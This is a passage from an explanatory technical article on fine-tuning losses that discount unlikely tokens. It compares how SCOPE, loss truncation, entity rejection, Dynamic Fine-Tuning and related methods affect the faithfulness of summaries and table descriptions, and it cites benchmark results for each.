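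On ToTTo, an entailment-based score for Llama 2 7B rose from 46.4 with ordinary fine-tuning to 51.9 with SCOPE. Human judges compared the two versions' descriptions of 125 tables and were told to penalize added information even if it was correct. They found SCOPE's descriptions more faithful in 40.0% of cases and less faithful in 15.2%. On XSum, an automatic faithfulness score rose from 56.3 to 65.1, while ROUGE fell from 34.9 to 27.6.

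SCOPE treats every target as the better text, though it does not assume that unsupported words have high loss. It would count the sentence that places Michael Dahlquist in Silkworm as the preferred answer. Its improvement on XSum is therefore surprising, since most XSum targets contain something unsupported. Perhaps the corrupted texts are so much less faithful than the targets that the comparison mainly teaches the model to use its input. ROUGE should fall somewhat if the model stops imitating the journalists' additions, but a lower score could also mean that the summaries are worse.

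### Two kinds of error

Truncation and rejection both rely on unsupported words being hard to predict. Cao and colleagues tested how well this works by giving their rejection model the beginnings of 240 summaries written by an ordinary BART model, up to each entity that people had labelled. They then recorded whether the model would write the same entity or reject it:

| Entity in the summary | Number | Kept | Rejected |
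|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 583 | 81.8% | 13.0% |
| Unsupported but true | 118 | 64.4% | 25.4% |
| Unsupported and false | 134 | 17.2% | 77.6% |

The model rejected most of the false additions but kept nearly two-thirds of the true ones, which count as misses for faithfulness because the source doesn't support them. This fits the earlier evidence that a model's confidence is a better indicator of truth than of support from the source. Truncation has the same weakness when an addition is familiar or follows a pattern. On XSum, Flores and Cohan measured lower loss on unsupported entities than on supported ones, so ranking by entity loss may even cause training to ignore the wrong examples.

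The method can also make the opposite error and discard supported words. It rejected only 13.0% of supported entities in this test, but supported entities were so common that they made up more than a third of all rejections. Raising *α* from 1 to 2 reduced the share of true entities rejected, supported or not, from about 15% to 6.8%, but the share of false entities rejected also fell, to 68.7%. Cao and colleagues add that their method might reject a correct figure that must be calculated from the article.

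Ignoring the tokens with the highest loss can also discard supported words in unusual phrasing, such as "partially successful against" in the summary about Milan's goalkeeper. To get summaries that copied less, Goyal and colleagues instead ignored the tokens with the *lowest* loss, so the model still learned from such phrases. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, ignoring 70% of the tokens reduced the share of summary words not found in the article from 27.9% to 24.0%.

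### Newer losses that discount unlikely words

Since 2025, researchers have proposed many similar losses for fine-tuning large language models, mostly to improve reasoning. The best known is Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), from Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*. It multiplies each token's loss by the model's confidence in that token:

$$L_{\mathrm{DFT}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\log p_t$$

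Here *p*ₜ is the confidence, and sg means the program treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. For a weekday with confidence 0.2, the push towards the annotator's word is 0.16 instead of 0.8. For a word with confidence 0.001, the push is close to zero.

DFT's loss has the same gradient as 1 − *p*ₜ, which is the total variation distance between the model's prediction and the one-hot target. In *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) had already derived a family of losses from that distance, citing hallucinated references as one motivation. At one end of the family, each token's loss is weighted by the token's probability, as in DFT.

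But DFT compares the model with one target at a time, not with the whole distribution. Suppose 60% of headlines continue with "on" and the model gives "on" a probability *q*. Its average loss is 0.6(1 − *q*) + 0.4*q* = 0.6 − 0.2*q*, which is lowest when *q* is 1. The model would therefore add a day to every headline, even with random sampling. If only 40% of the targets named a day, it would never add one. DFT should therefore suppress rare unsupported additions and amplify those that most annotators make. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, in practice, DFT quickly concentrates nearly all the probability on the most likely token.

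The main tests of these losses don't measure faithfulness. Wu and colleagues tested DFT on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. Across five mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 31.6% after DFT and 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether DFT made the model guess less often when it didn't know the answer.

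In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that such losses beat the ordinary loss on mathematics, where the models already gave the training answers high probability. They made little difference on medical reasoning and did worse than the ordinary loss on unfamiliar puzzles. Discounting unlikely words therefore works best with a strong model, but a strong model is also the most likely to give the band's name, Silkworm, a high probability already. DFT would then give the name nearly full weight, although the table doesn't mention it.

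Some variants treat uncertainty in the opposite way. *PriFT* (2026) describes Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning, which reduces the weight of tokens where the model's prediction is already concentrated and keeps it where the model is uncertain. It would still train the model on the weekday, which DFT discounts. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with several of these losses on mathematics, code and the retention of general abilities, but not on faithfulness. Developers already use such losses on large models. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model with 744 billion parameters using DFT's weights and a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

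Recent work on faithfulness tends instead to use direct evidence of whether a word is supported. *RAGognizer* (2026) gave four language models questions with retrieved documents, some of which did not contain the answer. The questions concerned facts too recent for the models to have learned in training, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the hallucinated tokens in the responses. Fine-tuning with these labels avoids treating an unlikely word as an unsupported one, but it depends on how accurately Gemini marks the tokens.
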